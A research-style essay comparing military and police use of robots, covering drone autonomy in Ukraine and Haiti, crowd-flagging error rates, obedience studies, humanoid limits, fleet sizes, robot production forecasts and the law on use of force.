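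Vision of Humanity reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drones can recognise 64 types of military equipment and continue an attack after they lose their radio or GPS signal. Russia's V2U, an explosive drone that searches for targets, can identify them without a human operator. It is unclear how often either army relies on these functions. A police drone would have a harder task, because it would have to recognise a particular suspect or a dangerous act, whereas a tank is recognisable from most angles.

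No police force is known to use a robot that can both choose a person on its own and hurt him. The Hangzhou machines run by themselves for most of the day but have no power over anyone, and the drones that kill people in Haiti have a pilot until the last second. At least a few weapons in Ukraine seem able to do the equivalent of both, and this difference between war and policing in 2026 matters more than whether the robots carry guns.

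Armies have made little use of humanoids so far. Foundation, an American company, is testing its Phantom humanoid in Ukraine for logistics and plans autonomous military operations later, according to OECD's *AI Humanoid Robots Deployed for Traffic Control and Military Logistics*, another AI-generated summary. China's military is looking into humanoids for patrols, logistics, urban operations and high-risk missions, NDTV Profit reports, citing Reuters. Urbanski writes that China trains robots for combat in dedicated centres, but he expects four-legged robots, aircraft and boats to do the fighting rather than humanoids.

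If he is right, the police may end up with more human-shaped robots than the army. A uniform and two arms help a robot direct traffic because drivers already know what the gestures mean, while on the front line, human height mostly makes a robot easier to hit.

### Who is ahead?

The table sets the five policing tasks beside their nearest equivalents in war and adds the supply work that most military ground robots do.

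| Task | Police and forces acting as police | Armies at war | Who decides on force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Patrol robots in Chinese cities; reconnaissance drones in Haiti | Drones along the front in Ukraine | No force used |
| Directing and warning | Nearly 50 SUPCON traffic robots in about eight Chinese cities, August 2026 (company figure) | Orders to surrendering soldiers, through remote-controlled machines | No force by police robots; human operators in war |
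| Dispersing a crowd | Tear-gas drones at the Gaza fence (2018) and in India (2024); riot humanoids only as exhibits | No close equivalent | Human pilots |
| Detaining a person | No known case | Two Russians surrendered to machines in 2025 (Ukrainian claim) | Human operators |
| Lethal force | Haiti: 141 drone operations and at least 1,243 dead by January 2026 | Thousands of explosive drones a month in Ukraine | Pilots in Haiti; mostly pilots in Ukraine, but some drones can select targets |
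| Carrying supplies and the wounded | Not a policing task | Most of Ukraine's 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026 | No force used |

Police are ahead of armies in one kind of unarmed work, standing among the public and telling people what to do, but armies at war have little use for it. In unarmed work as a whole, armies are far ahead. If all of SUPCON's 50 or so robots had worked every day in October, they would have completed about 1,550 shifts, while Ukraine's ground robots completed twenty times as many missions. A shift and a supply run aren't the same amount of work, but the gap is too wide for that difference to change the conclusion.

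Armies also have more lethal machines than police do, and theirs can do more without a pilot. Civilians still face lethal drones, as in Haiti, because a government that has pilots can use piloted drones on its own population if it is willing to ignore the rules for police.

Neither armies nor police have made much progress in using robots to detain people. The two Russians walked towards their captors with their hands up because they would probably have been killed otherwise, so no machine had to touch them. A drunk man outside a bar has no such reason to cooperate with a robot. If he sat down on the pavement and refused to move, no robot now in service could take him to a police station.

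## Can a machine built for war control a crowd or make an arrest?

The Ukrainian robot that held a position for 45 days was armed with a machine gun. Its operator's job was fairly simple, because anyone who approached from the Russian side was probably an enemy, and the operator had to stop them. If the same robot stood on a bridge where several hundred people were ignoring an order to leave, its operator could see who was throwing bottles but could respond only by shooting.

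In both jobs, a machine has to tell people apart, choose how much force to use, touch people without injuring them, get them to obey, and keep working when someone attacks it. War is harder on the machine itself, because the enemy jams its radio and fires heavy weapons at it, and it has to cross mud and rubble. But policing is harder in most other ways. Most people near a police robot are bystanders, their intentions are often unclear, and the robot will eventually have to restrain someone who resists, which armour and a good engine don't help it do.

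### Fifty violent people in a crowd of 10,000

Suppose 50 people in a crowd of 10,000 are violent, and the police have software that flags violent people on camera. It correctly flags 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. These rates are invented, but software that achieved them would seem accurate. It would flag about 48 violent people and about 100 peaceful ones, so about two out of three people flagged would have done nothing violent.

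Suppose a military drone has the same error rates and flies over 100 vehicles, 80 of them hostile. On average, it correctly flags 76 vehicles and wrongly flags 0.2.

The difference comes from how common the targets are. If p is the share of targets in the group, d the share of targets that the software catches and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

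pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The formula gives 32 per cent for the crowd, where p is 0.005, and 99.7 per cent for the vehicles, where p is 0.8. To make a flag in the crowd as reliable as a flag on a vehicle, the police would need software that wrongly flags about one peaceful person in 80,000 instead of one in 100.

The calculation favours machines on an open front line, but not armies in general. On a road full of refugees, where only 5 of 100 vehicles are hostile, about one flag in six is wrong. Soldiers looking for 10 fighters among a city's 10,000 residents would get about ten false flags for every correct one, a worse result than the riot police get. Police, however, may have no trouble picking out the robbers in a bank.

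The example also treats violence as a fixed property, like being a tank, but a man who throws a bottle may be bandaging a stranger five minutes later. The software therefore has to keep checking, and each check could be wrong. If it checked everyone once a minute and its mistakes were independent, then over an hour it would wrongly flag about 4,500 peaceful people at least once. Real mistakes would probably cluster on the same people, such as a man who waves his arms when he talks, so the true number would be lower.

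Repeated checks can also help. If the software had to flag someone twice before the police acted, and its mistakes were again independent, it would pick out about 45 violent people and only one peaceful person. This could work well for a fight that lasts a minute, but it works badly for a thrown bottle, because the thrower may be standing still like everybody else by the second check.

Giving both systems the same error rates understates the police system's errors, because someone who raises an arm may be about to throw something, wave or take a photograph. The example also ignores how much harm each mistake does. If an officer checks the video before anyone acts, 100 false flags take up some of his time, but if a robot gives an electric shock to everyone it flags, it hurts 100 innocent people. A single wrongly flagged vehicle could also be a full bus, in which case one mistake could harm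 many people.

A machine may respond wrongly even when it sees correctly what someone is doing. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, imagines a police drone that looks for trespassers in an abandoned building and sees a woman shoot at a man. The drone stuns her with a Taser, but the two were playing airsoft, a game with replica guns. Human officers make this kind of mistake too. The paper mentions Swedish police who shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun.

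A robot therefore doesn't have to be perfect to match people, but it does need options between doing nothing and firing. An officer can shout, wait, step back or fetch a colleague who knows the person, and can change his mind a few seconds later. An explosive drone can act on a person only by detonating, which also destroys the drone.

### A robot against a school shooter

In some emergencies, such as a school shooting, the dangerous person is usually obvious once a camera has found him, and a robot may be able to save lives without a weapon. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, tested this by having 150 male university students and staff play the shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the site of a massacre in the United States. Each had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as he could. For 120 of the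 men, two robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the way or distract them. The other 30 faced no robots.

| What the robots did | Average number of victims | Change from no robot |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 | – |
| Moved in front of the shooter | 32.1 | −9% |
| Moved in front, with lights and siren | 29.2 | −17% |
| Followed five metres behind, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 | −30% |
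| Moved in front, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 | −47% |

Smoke accounted for most of the reduction in victims, and a robot that only got in the way made little difference. Across all four robot conditions, the number of victims fell by about a quarter, but that result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after McClurg corrects for the number of comparisons in the study. The result for the best condition easily passes it. At one point McClurg describes the no-robot group as coming from an earlier study, which would make the comparison somewhat less reliable.

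The simulation's assumptions also favoured the robots. Cameras gave them the shooter's location, their sensors made no errors, and they could move 30 per cent faster than he walked. McClurg leaves for later research the question of shooters who learn to ignore the robot or destroy it. The robots never touched anyone and were meant to delay the shooter until the police arrived. An army could probably supply an expendable machine that fills a corridor with smoke, but someone would still have to disarm the shooter.

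### Would people obey it?

The men playing shooters had no reason to cooperate with a robot, but police depend on people cooperating because they rarely have enough officers to carry everyone off a bridge.

People sometimes obey even an unimpressive robot. James Young, Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba asked volunteers to rename computer files for 80 minutes and told them they could leave at any time. When volunteers tried to stop, the experimenter pressed them to go on, with up to four increasingly firm prompts. The experimenter was an actor in a lab coat for half of the volunteers and a 58-centimetre robot with a childlike voice for the rest. Young and Cormier report in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that 86 per cent obeyed the man to the end and 46 per cent obeyed the robot. Some volunteers said afterwards that they had carried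 on even though they thought the robot might be broken.

It is remarkable that a knee-high robot got 46 per cent of the volunteers to obey it, but if the same share of a crowd left a bridge, the other 54 per cent would still block it. The volunteers had also come to help with a study and knew that a university had put the robot in charge, whereas many demonstrators come intending to disobey.

A crowd may also behave differently from the people in it. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which a robot outside a locked student dormitory asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. The samples were small, and the robot was asking a favour rather than giving an order, but the results are a reason to doubt that a robot which one pedestrian obeys will have the same effect on a crowd of five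 hundred.

People seem less willing to obey a robot when it punishes them. McClurg cites an experiment in which people were less willing to comply with punishments from a robot and may not have accepted its authority to punish them. McClurg also reviews earlier work and finds mixed results on whether people obey a robot more if it looks human. *Robot Peacekeepers*, a study of robots with non-lethal weapons, notes that people tend to trust human-like robots more, but not when the robot is commanding them. Looking human might therefore help a robot that answers questions about parking but not one that clears a street.

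In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots*, 320 people watched a video of a robot guard that checked visitors' passes, sent people back if it could not verify them, and used a non-lethal device on one of three visitors. The robot's reliability affected how much the viewers trusted it. But trusting a robot guard on video is easier than obeying one that is aiming a device at you.

Security companies rely partly on intimidation. William Santana Li, the head of Knightscope, which makes a patrol robot called the K5, compares the robot to a marked police car parked in a high-risk area. In Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Knightscope K5 robot*, he describes the effect on an offender of meeting "a 5 ft tall, 400 lb machine" with flashing lights. He also calls arming his robots a "bright red line". People slow down for a parked police car in case an officer is nearby. The robot would probably lose much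 of its effect if offenders learned that no officer would ever come.

Armed military machines can make people surrender because they fear being killed, as the two Russian soldiers did in 2025. Police can't lawfully use a robot to make the same threat against a woman who sits down in the road.

### Holding on to someone

Someone who refuses to move has to be carried, and current humanoids are poorly suited to that. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German research institute, assessed China's robot industry in April 2026. Its paper *Embodied AI* concludes that Chinese humanoids still lack precision and dexterity and mostly do limited tasks in trials at particular sites. The founder of UBTECH, which is supplying robots for the border crossing in Guangxi, says factory humanoids are "only half as efficient as humans".

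Most trials of humanoid robots involve factory and warehouse work. UBTECH's humanoids inspect products, sort materials and assemble simple parts in electric-car plants. Kepler's K2 can carry up to 30 kilograms, so two of them could carry 60 kilograms between them, which is less than most men weigh. Humanoids also have trouble coordinating several steps or fitting small parts together, and making an arrest would be harder because a person, unlike a car part, can move and resist.

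MERICS says the robots in demonstrations such as kickboxing videos are usually following a program or a human operator. Remote control could let an officer make judgements for a police robot, such as when to let go of someone. But it would do little to make up for the robot's weak hands, and the government would still depend on a human enforcer.

Better AI alone may not solve the problem quickly. Developers can train a language model on huge amounts of existing text, but MERICS notes that data on touch and movement are scarce and hard for companies to share because their robots differ. Some companies build centres where robots practise, and others use simulations, but a frightened person who twists, goes limp or bites is much harder to simulate than a box.

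Humanoids are improving very quickly at some things. According to the Macao Government Information Bureau, the fastest one in Beijing's E-Town half-marathon took 2 hours and 40 minutes in 2025 and 50 minutes in 2026, which is faster than the human world record. An assessment from April 2026 could therefore soon be out of date. But runners don't have to grip anything or deal with people grabbing their legs. In VnExpress' *China’s humanoid robots leap from stumbles to kung fu flips*, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says humanoids must still prove reliable in complex places full of people before they can do delicate work such as healthcare. An arrest also requires handling a person carefully, and that person may be fighting back.

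Balance is another difficulty, because an emergency stop makes most factory machines safer, but a humanoid that loses power can fall, perhaps on top of the person it is holding. The International Organization for Standardization is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said in early 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and hoped to publish it around May 2028.

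In June 2026 the standard was still a committee draft. ISO limits it to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access. It doesn't cover robots that an operator steers throughout, or robots outside industry, including military ones. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots, and Franklin says humanoids sit on the boundary between industrial and service robots. ISO standards are voluntary, so they wouldn't stop a police force from using humanoids on the street now. But experts are still working out how a balancing robot can be safe around factory workers, and the standard's planned date is only about three years before 2031, when Ivan Sun expects robots to be able to arrest people.

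China's industry ministry also proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids in December 2026, which would require the robots to identify themselves as robots for as long as they are switched on. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) describes the proposal as mainly about emotional dependence, privacy and accountability, and does not mention restraining people.

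Military research may eventually help improve police robots' hands. Baptista, a Reuters journalist, reviewed more than 100 Chinese military procurement notices and other material on humanoids. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, the Chinese military's work on humanoids focuses particularly on perception, physical manipulation and training data, which a police robot would also need.

But armies can use robots without hands for many tasks, and they could automate much of their fighting before anyone builds a robot that can handcuff a drunk person. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that robots with wheels, tracks or four legs would generally remain cheaper and easier to use for simple reconnaissance and supply missions. Humanoid Guide's *China accelerates research into military humanoid robots* also describes a US Army competition for humanoids that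 can scout, clear obstacles, handle hazardous materials and fight in cities.

### When people fight back

Civilians have already attacked robots with simple means. Colledanchise lists a hitchhiking robot that someone decapitated in Philadelphia, a security robot that a man knocked to the ground in Silicon Valley, and another robot that people in San Francisco covered in barbecue sauce and wrapped in a tarpaulin. Military engineering would help against some of these attacks, since a robot that can survive shell fragments should also survive a baseball bat.

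A police robot has to stay close to people, so its weight can be dangerous. A machine heavy enough to hold its position when a crowd pushes it is heavy enough to crush someone's foot, and if the crowd tips it over, it may land on a child. On the front line, the people nearest to a robot are often either enemies or soldiers who know to keep clear.

People can also fool a robot without damaging it. Colledanchise showed object-recognition software a printed picture of a fire extinguisher, and the software identified it as a fire extinguisher with 94 per cent confidence. In another example from the paper, criminals keep moving cardboard boxes into a delivery robot's path until it turns into an alley, where they steal it. Armies use decoys too, and a commander expects to lose some robots to them, but a police chief would find it harder to justify a robot that chased a cardboard cutout of a gunman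 through a school.

A patrol robot can frighten people into attacking it even when it behaves well. In *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) describe a tired person walking home at night with a robot behind. The robot keeps a polite distance, which feels like being stalked, and then speeds up to overtake. They argue that under American law a robot is property with no right to preserve itself, so a person who reasonably fears imminent physical harm from it may be justified in destroying it.

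### Why a city might be easier

There is a good case that streets will be easier for robots to work in than battlefields. Cities already have detailed maps and mobile networks, whereas Ukraine's self-driving robot needed soldiers to scan its route first. Most people a police robot meets are unarmed, and it does not come under artillery fire. When its software cannot determine what to do, it can contact an officer or a large AI model in a data centre. If it breaks down, a van can collect it.

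A robot also has no life to defend. An officer may have to shoot a man who comes at him with a knife, but a robot can back away or let the man stab it. This removes one of the hardest decisions in policing, unless the man turns on somebody else. It could make robots safer than nervous officers, but people may soon learn that a robot won't use force to protect itself.

The strongest objection to the crowd calculation is that some governments don't care which 50 people are violent. A government that has banned the gathering can treat all 10,000 people as offenders. Nobody in the crowd is then flagged wrongly by the government's own standard, and the software only has to detect people. Tear gas from a drone suits such a government because it affects everyone underneath.

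This argument is convincing for clearing a square but much less so for making arrests afterwards. A government that wants to question the organisers has to find particular people and bring them in alive. If it accepts some injuries, it can use robots with cruder hands, but they still have to climb the stairs, get through a locked door and bring a struggling person back down. The government could instead order people to walk to the van or be shot. Many would obey, but if someone lay down on the floor, the robot would have to kill him or leave him there, and the government couldn't question him in either case.

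### Which tasks could it do?

Surveillance is the military task that needs the least change for police work. A reconnaissance drone that can follow a soldier through a ruined village can also follow a suspect through a town, and its mistakes do limited harm if an officer checks its reports before anyone acts. Recognizing what people are doing is harder than following them.

A military machine would add little when the job is to direct or warn people. The robots in Hangzhou already do this with speech and gestures, and a machine gun is unsuitable for enforcing a helmet rule.

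A forecast should give two capability dates for dispersing a crowd. Driving everyone out of a square is close to what police already do with piloted drones, and automating it looks easier than automating most front-line fighting. Removing the bottle-throwers while letting everyone else continue their protest could take much longer, because the machine must recognise the right people and then reach them through the crowd. A good military robot would be only a partial step towards that.

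Progress on military robots helps least with detention. A robot army could plausibly exist years before a robot that can reliably arrest someone who resists, unless something like the superintelligence in *AI 2027* designs the robot's hands. Sun's date of 2031 would require humanoids to improve at handling people about as fast as they have improved at running, and MERICS's assessment shows little sign of that.

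A government that ignores the rules for police can already use military machines for lethal force, as Haiti shows. Lawful lethal force by robots is much further off in most situations. An active shooter may be an early exception, because it is so clear what he is doing. A man running with a knife is a harder case, because the robot has about two seconds to determine whether he is running at a passer-by or past him.

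## How many machines would each job take?

A robot that could carry a struggling man to a police station would change little if only a few hundred existed. The number a country needs depends on the job. An army needs enough to beat a particular enemy that will destroy some of them. A police force has to be present wherever people live, at all hours and for years, so the number it needs depends on its own country's population.

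### A police force for 100 million people

The United Nations' *International Statistics on Crime and Justice* reports that population explains about 87 per cent of the variation in police numbers between countries, and that the median country had 303 officers per 100,000 people. Those figures date from 2000 to 2006, but 300 is still a reasonable round number. Wahl's *Eurostat Statistics on Prisons in 2022* gives an average of 341 for the European Union in 2020–2022. A few governments keep far more police. Bahrain, for example, reported 1,867 per 100,000.

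An invented country of 100 million people, with 300 officers per 100,000, has 300,000 officers, but only some are on duty at once. The National Policing Institute, an American research organisation, calculates that filling one eight-hour shift every day of the year takes 2,912 hours, while an officer's standard paid year has 2,080. Filling one post for three shifts a day therefore takes 4.2 officers, and holidays, sickness and training raise the figure towards five. At four to five officers per post, the country can keep at most 60,000 to 75,000 posts filled day and night. The actual number is lower because many officers are detectives, managers or instructors.

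Suppose that one machine does one officer's work on post and is fit for duty 70 per cent of the time. If F is the number of officers, r the number needed to fill one post around the clock and a the share of the time a machine is available, the number of machines is

M = F / (r × a).

This gives about 86,000 to 107,000 machines. Each replaces roughly three officers, mainly because it needs no sleep or holidays. The European Union had 1,537,588 police officers in 2023, according to Eurostat's *Police, court and prison personnel statistics* (2025), and the same calculation gives 440,000 to 550,000 machines.

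The assumption that one robot does the work of one officer could be wrong in either direction. One drone may watch an area that would take ten officers on foot. But a robot that can only direct traffic has to call someone to arrest a drunk driver, while an officer directing traffic can make the arrest.

### The cost of being there all day

The figure of 70 per cent is a guess, and it leaves each machine about seven hours a day for charging, repairs and travel. Hangzhou's traffic robots work 11 hours a day, or 46 per cent of the time, according to their maker. At that rate the country would need 131,000 to 164,000 machines. But the robots may stop at 6 p.m. because traffic thins out, so their current hours are weak evidence of what they could do if the police wanted them at night.

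Factory robots already work longer hours. AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, tested eight of its robots around the clock on a tablet production line for six days in June 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). But a factory has level floors and nearby sockets, and nobody there is trying to push the robots over.

Wear and vandalism add a steady demand for new machines. To illustrate with invented rates, if a police robot lasts five years, a fleet of 100,000 needs 20,000 replacements a year. If vandals also destroy 1 per cent of the fleet each month, it needs another 12,000 a year. Minor attacks also take robots out of service. A robot wrapped in a tarpaulin may need no new parts, but it can't work until a person comes to unwrap it.

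Supervisors could cost more than repairs. If each robot on duty needed its own supervisor, as a piloted drone does, the country would still need up to 300,000 people to cover all the shifts. That number would fall to 30,000 with one supervisor for every ten robots, and to 3,000 with one for every hundred. The right ratio depends on how often robots need help and whether they need it at the same time. One person may be able to supervise a hundred robots on a quiet morning, but not during a riot, when fifty of them need instructions at once.

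### When the population resists

A government facing serious unrest needs many more people than an ordinary police force has. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, compared how many soldiers and police governments had used to keep or restore order in different places. He argued that the size of the force needed depends more on the size of the population than on the number of rebels, because the force has to protect and control everybody. The table applies some of his ratios to the invented country, using the same assumptions about shifts and availability as before.

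| Case | Soldiers and police per 1,000 people | People needed for 100 million | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ordinary policing, 1993 | 2.3 | 230,000 | 66,000–82,000 |
| Punjab, India, campaign against Sikh militants | 5.7 | 570,000 | 163,000–204,000 |
| Dominican Republic, US intervention, 1965 | 6.6 | 660,000 | 189,000–236,000 |
| Malaya in 1952; Northern Ireland for over 25 years | About 20 | 2 million | 571,000–714,000 |

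Quinlivan's ratios count everyone in the force, including people who are asleep or on leave, so a force of 2 million fills fewer than 2 million posts at any one time. The upper limit of 2 million machines assumes that each machine replaces only one person. That could happen if robots had to work in groups of three or four to avoid being overturned.

A brutal government does not necessarily need fewer enforcers. Human rights groups accused the security forces in Punjab of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, and the campaign still required about 115,000 enforcers for a population of 20.2 million.

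Later researchers have disputed the figure of 20 per 1,000, which became a popular rule of thumb. In *Troop Density*, a historical study of seven military operations, McGrath argues that it rests on questionable assumptions. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) reviews statistical studies of whether more troops per inhabitant lead to better results against insurgents. Three, including the institute's own, found no meaningful relationship, and a fourth found one. Two more found a relationship in the particular areas where troops were operating, but one of these found no support for 20 per 1,000 as a threshold.

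The lowest estimates are close to ordinary police numbers. Small Wars Journal describes a 2009 analysis of 42 conflicts by the US Army's Center for Army Analysis, which put the minimum at 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 residents, with more needed as violence increases. For 100 million people that is 280,000 soldiers, slightly fewer than the invented country's police. The estimates for unrest therefore differ by a factor of seven, even if a robot is as useful as a soldier. Quinlivan calls his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and says that a large force doesn't guarantee success.

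A government might also concentrate its machines in the capital. Quinlivan thinks a foreign force must bring the capital under control quickly or lose its credibility, and a threatened government at home faces much the same problem. In a capital of 10 million people, 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents comes to 200,000 personnel, or 57,000 to 71,000 machines. The country's ordinary police fleet would be enough if the government could leave other cities with very little policing for a while.

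Robots would have a particular advantage in a long occupation. Quinlivan calculated that keeping 10 soldiers per 1,000 people in a city of one million could take about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. Within two years, every infantry soldier would have served there, and many would have started a second tour. An army wouldn't have to rotate robots home, though it would still have to rotate the people who repair and supervise them.

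### What an army uses up

In a war between armies, the number of robots a country needs depends on its enemy, so there is no obvious point at which it has enough. If the enemy doubles its own force or finds a better way to destroy the country's robots, the country needs more, even though its population hasn't changed.

Losses matter as much as the number in service. To keep N machines in the field when each lasts T years on average, an army needs N/T new ones a year. An army with 100,000 ground robots that last two months would need 600,000 a year, thirty times as many as a police force with 100,000 robots that last five years. The two-month figure is invented, but an explosive drone lasts for only one attack.

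Ukraine's published totals give an idea of the scale, although they count missions and production rather than losses. If its ground robots survived ten missions on average, Ukraine lost about 3,100 of them in the roughly 31,400 missions of October 2026. If they survived only three, it lost about 10,500. Flying machines are used up much faster. Russia fired more than 50,000 Shahed attack drones at Ukraine in 2025, according to RUSI's guest commentary. Ukraine's output that year was around forty times the invented country's peacetime police fleet, although most of these machines are much simpler than a robot that could make an arrest.

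The contrast between army and police is weaker when the army is at peace or the country is close to revolt. An army at peace loses few machines and can build up a stock over several years. Police in a country close to revolt may lose machines almost as fast as an army at war. If crowds destroyed 10 per cent of a fleet of 600,000 every month, the government would need 720,000 new robots a year to keep the same number on the streets.

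### How fast could factories supply them?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how many robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030. In its main scenario, robots become able to do most manual work and demand jumps at the end of 2027. The table compares the report's more cautious estimates with a police fleet of 100,000, on the unrealistic assumption that the police get every robot made.

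| | World output in 2025 | Achievable yearly rate by end of 2030 | Time to make 100,000 at the 2025 rate | Time at the 2030 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | Over 6 years | 12–24 days |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 2–5 million | 15 months | 7–18 days |
| Drones | About 16 million | 100–200 million | 2–3 days | 4–9 hours |

Denain and Rivière call the figures for humanoids and four-legged robots "clearly achievable". They consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible and 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a good central estimate. They are less confident about more than 15 million humanoids, which would require the expansion to go unusually well.

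The main limit is the supply of reducers, sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. If every reducer of the scarcest types went into robots of one kind, the world's current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids or 750,000 four-legged robots a year. Denain and Rivière expect the supply to grow, since reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can be quicker.

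The limit on parts may affect police robots more than most, because a robot that arrests people has more use for dexterous hands than one that moves boxes. Denain and Rivière's estimate assumes a fairly simple humanoid without very dexterous hands. They note that hands as complex as those on Tesla's Optimus robot could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. With today's supply, that could cut the ceiling to roughly 170,000 humanoids a year. This calculation is crude because fingers take smaller reducers than thighs do.

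These estimates leave out robots that build other robots and assume that people manage the expansion. *AI 2027* forecasts a million robots a month two years earlier, on the assumption that superintelligence manages the expansion. But Denain and Rivière also assume an early breakthrough. If robots can't do most manual work until 2032, the surge in demand will presumably come later too. The date by which a given number of humanoids exist therefore depends partly on when robots can do the work.

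AgiBot's experience in 2026 supports this. The company had made 15,000 humanoids by June and expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 that year, about three times the world's output in 2025. One of its executives said the main obstacle to selling more was finding profitable uses for the robots, not making them. AgiBot has reason to advertise its capacity, but his claim fits Denain and Rivière's finding that most buyers still want humanoids for research or marketing.

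Large orders are also weaker evidence than deliveries. RUSI's commentary says that of 22,320 systems ordered under the Pentagon's drone initiative, fewer than 3,000 had arrived by mid-2026. It also repeats an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year if ordered to. That is hard to believe, because by Denain and Rivière's figures the whole world made 16 million drones in 2025, and making a billion a year would be difficult even by the end of 2030.

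### Would the police have to wait for the army?

The stock date for watching has probably already arrived in any country that can import drones freely. Small drones need frequent charging, but even with ten for every post, the invented country would need only 750,000, or 17 days of the world's output in 2025. It would be no harder to find enough drones to drop tear gas on crowds. To detain people, the country has to wait for humanoids or some other machine with arms.

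If humanoid production reaches 1.5 million a year, letting an army have the first million would delay the police by about eight months. That is short compared with the years that a new law or better robot hands might take. It is also doubtful that the army would want a million humanoids. Even if it prefers other machines, the two forces would compete for parts, because different kinds of robots may use the same actuators, batteries and sensors, and China makes 90 to 98 per cent of the magnets in their motors.

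The wait would be longer for a country that has to buy its robots abroad. Chinese companies had nearly 90 per cent of the humanoid market in 2025, according to RUSI's commentary. If every country wanted robot police in the same proportion as the invented country, the world would need about 7 to 9 million machines. Making them would take two to six years at 1.5 to 3 million a year, even if no factory, warehouse or army bought any.

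During a long war, the number of robots each job needs could separate the two timelines by many years. Suppose the invented country can obtain 150,000 suitable robots a year. In peacetime, it could equip its police within nine months, even if the army got all the robots it needed first. If its army were losing 600,000 robots a year, the police would get none until the war ended or the generals accepted a smaller robot force. A government that feared its own population more than the enemy might divide the robots differently.

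## Does the law leave robots more room at war or at home?

The law gives robots far more room to kill in war than at home. A soldier whose drone finds an enemy fighter asleep beside a rifle may kill him, but a police officer may not kill a wanted robber found the same way, because a sleeping man isn't threatening anyone. The law is less one-sided about other tasks. Police may use tear gas that an army may not use against its enemy, and the governments now negotiating limits on autonomous weapons have mostly talked about war.

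### What the rules ask of a machine

In war, each side must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Nobody may attack a fighter who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. An army may generally attack any other enemy fighter without warning him or trying to capture him first.

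Both sets of rules require force to be proportionate, but they define proportion differently. In war, a commander compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage of the attack, and the enemy fighter's life doesn't enter the comparison. A police officer has to compare the force with the threat a particular person poses, so the officer has to weigh the suspect's own life.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, derives three tests from the United Nations standards for police. A killing is lawful only if the force is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Under the Basic Principles of 1990, officers may use firearms only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may do so to defend against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest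 someone who presents such a danger or stop him escaping. Officers must also get medical help to the people they injure.

Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary*, a legal study of autonomous weapons, describes this as a duty to individuate force, and contrasts it with war, where the law allows killing people because of the category they belong to. Software is well suited to applying categories, but police may not shoot anyone on sight for belonging to one.

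The UN human rights office's 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons applies the tests of necessity and proportion to tear gas and electric shock as well. That year the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that police should use tear gas on a crowd only as a last resort, after warning people aloud and giving them time to leave. Police also shouldn't fire tear gas in closed spaces or use a Taser on someone standing on a wall, so a machine would have to assess the surroundings as well as the person.

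### Heyns's argument against police robots

In a 2014 report to the UN General Assembly, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings by states, questioned whether even remote-controlled weapons should be as readily lawful in policing as in war. He wrote that a state's relationship with the people under its protection is very different from its relationship with its wartime enemies, so police have a much stronger duty to consider each case, including what the person intends, before they use force. He added that unmanned machines generally can't capture anyone, so their users have to rely on force.

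Heyns told a General Assembly committee that these machines "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as keeping force as low as possible and helping people in need, according to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*. He thought autonomy made this worse. He doubted that a machine could understand human intentions well enough to choose the right level of force, and thought that using machines against people at home would often insult their dignity.

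One of the machines he described shows how little a formal warning can achieve. A German company had developed a system that releases tear gas if an intruder ignores a warning and walks further into a restricted area. The system gives the warning that the rules require, but it would presumably gas someone who is deaf or doesn't speak the language.

Heyns also argued that better technology raises the standard for the people who use it. If a machine lets police control force more precisely, they have a stronger duty to use as little of it as possible. A government that sends a robot instead of an officer can also no longer justify shooting as self-defence.

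Human Rights Watch adds that a machine could misread people in several ways. Someone who meets an armed robot may not know how to behave, and the robot could take their fear for a threat. In a fight between two groups of demonstrators, it would have to tell the person who struck first from the one who hit back. Peaceful protesters sometimes wear gas masks or carry mock weapons to make a point, which a robot could also misread.

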